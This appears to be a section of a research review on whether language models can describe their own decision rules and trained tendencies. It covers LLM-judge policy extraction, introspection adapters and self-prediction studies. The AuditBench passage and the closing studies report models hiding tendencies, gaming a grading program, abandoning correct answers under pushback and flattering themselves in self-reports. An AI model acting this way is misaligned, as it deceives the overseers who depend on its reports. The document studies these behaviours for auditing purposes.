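A model's ability to reason in rhyme when instructed doesn't show that rhyme plays any part in its ordinary reasoning. Similarly, if a model answers better when told to work "bottom-up", that doesn't show that bottom-up reasoning produced its earlier successes. Easier questions might lead to both bottom-up reasoning and correct answers. A more direct test would check that each response used the requested strategy and compare responses to the same question.

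### Rules extracted from a model acting as judge

A description can also reproduce a model's decisions without helping people understand them. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracted written rules from two models that decide whether a request is harmful, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaGuard.

For each decision, another language model proposes reasons on both sides, and the method keeps those supported by the words that most influenced the decision. One model classified the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. The explanation was that the question mentioned cutting off heads and contained distressing imagery, despite the culinary context. The method then clusters similar reasons, names each cluster and turns the result into general rules. A separate program estimates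 whether each reason implies its cluster's name, to catch names that don't fit.

Fidelity, the share of requests on which the rules and the judge agreed, ranged from 71% to 98% for Granite Guardian and from 57% to 97% for LlamaGuard across seven collections of text. Some of the highest figures come from collections of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, where the single rule "everything is harmful" would also agree with the judge most of the time.

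Eighteen people from the researchers' organisation then predicted a judge's decisions on ten requests, using either the new rules or rules from an older method based on single words. Those using the new rules were right 60% of the time and those using the older method's rules 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gajcin and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations can be hard to understand.

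That may be true, but the requests came from a collection called XSTest, on which the new rules were among the least faithful. They agreed with Granite Guardian 74% of the time and with LlamaGuard 60%. A person who applied them perfectly would be expected to score no higher than that, so the 60% could reflect inaccurate rules as much as confusing ones. Comparing what people think the rules imply with what they actually imply would separate the two problems. The participants rated the new rules as more useful, which shows that people can like an explanation without predicting any better from it.

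Fidelity in this sense is also weaker than faithfulness to what drives the model, because two sets of rules can give the same verdicts for different reasons. A rule about distressing imagery would be more convincing if removing the imagery from a request, while keeping everything else the same, changed the judge's verdict.

### Models with a known tendency

Nobody knows for certain what the right description of most models would be, but researchers can create a known answer by training a tendency into a model and then asking the model to describe it. In a 2025 experiment summarised in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on examples of risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to lotteries. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models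 trained on the same data.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detail. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character judged options by five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes, and w₁ to w₅ are random weights between −100 and 100. The team trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights. They used new choices to estimate the weights that the models had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and the learned weights:

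| When the model reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A merely plausible answer would fail this test, because most people like high ceilings but Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ones as high ones. The reports were far from complete, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know whether the models produced their reports by examining themselves.

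A model can have a tendency without being able to describe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeats the experiment on open models and finds that even small ones quickly learned to make the right choices. Accurate reports of random preferences, however, began to appear only in a model with 32 billion parameters. Further training on choices alone raised that model's performance on the choices modestly, to 0.92, and the faithfulness of its reports much more, to 0.83.

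According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a single steering vector can fully reproduce these self-descriptions, but only within one subject area. The model may be detecting the change in its own activity. A simpler possibility is that a vector that makes the model favor risk also makes the word "risk-seeking" more likely in any answer, including one about the model itself. The description would then be correct, but it would be no reason to trust the model's account of a tendency that doesn't also make the word for it more likely.

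### Training models to report what they have learned

Models often fail to describe their own tendencies correctly without help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of models known tendencies, such as always choosing the cheapest home, and trained one adapter (a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model) to make all of them describe what they had learned. Without the adapter, models in the Qwen3 family described their tendencies correctly less than 10% of the time. With it, the smallest model tested was right 37.7% of the time and the largest 77.3%, on tendencies that were not in the adapter's training data.

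The adapter also helped with AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have learned to hide a tendency. An agent that used the adapter identified the tendency 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method, although it could make ten guesses for each model. One model had learned 52 habits that served a single aim, to get high scores from the program that graded its answers. With the adapter, the model accurately described 16 of the habits, but it never described the aim that explained them.

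The main weakness is false reports. A model with none of the tendencies the adapter learned to describe often reports one of them anyway. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a separate adapter for each model on the data that had given the model its tendency. Their method detected all seven tendencies they tried, including some the earlier adapter had missed, and roughly halved the rate of false reports. But it needs that training data, which outsiders rarely have.

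### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

Tendencies that nobody deliberately trained into a model are harder to test, because a model can describe them well just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, controlled for this. They measured how often nine models, three of them in two versions, did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They then compared the measured rates with several kinds of prediction:

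| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself | 0.04 |
| The same, after it had seen the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its account of "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' accounts of themselves were no better than their accounts of AI agents in general. Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this, since in some tests up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Asking a model about itself consistently made the answer more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

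These results don't contradict those of Plunkett and colleagues. Random preferences are unlike anything a typical assistant would have, so only a model that had learned them could report them. But few natural tendencies are so unusual, so the same control should be used when a model names its own reasoning steps or values. If its description fits another model's outputs equally well, the description may be apt without being evidence about the model that wrote it.

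Researchers could also use models with known tendencies to test labelling methods that never ask a model about itself. For example, they could train a model to check half of its solutions by substitution instead of a tenth, then cluster and label its reasoning from before and after the training. A method that reported only "greater thoroughness" would describe the new reasoning accurately but miss the specific change. Identifying the change would be weaker evidence that the method works on ordinary models, because a habit that researchers add is probably easier to find than one that developed along with everything else the model learned.
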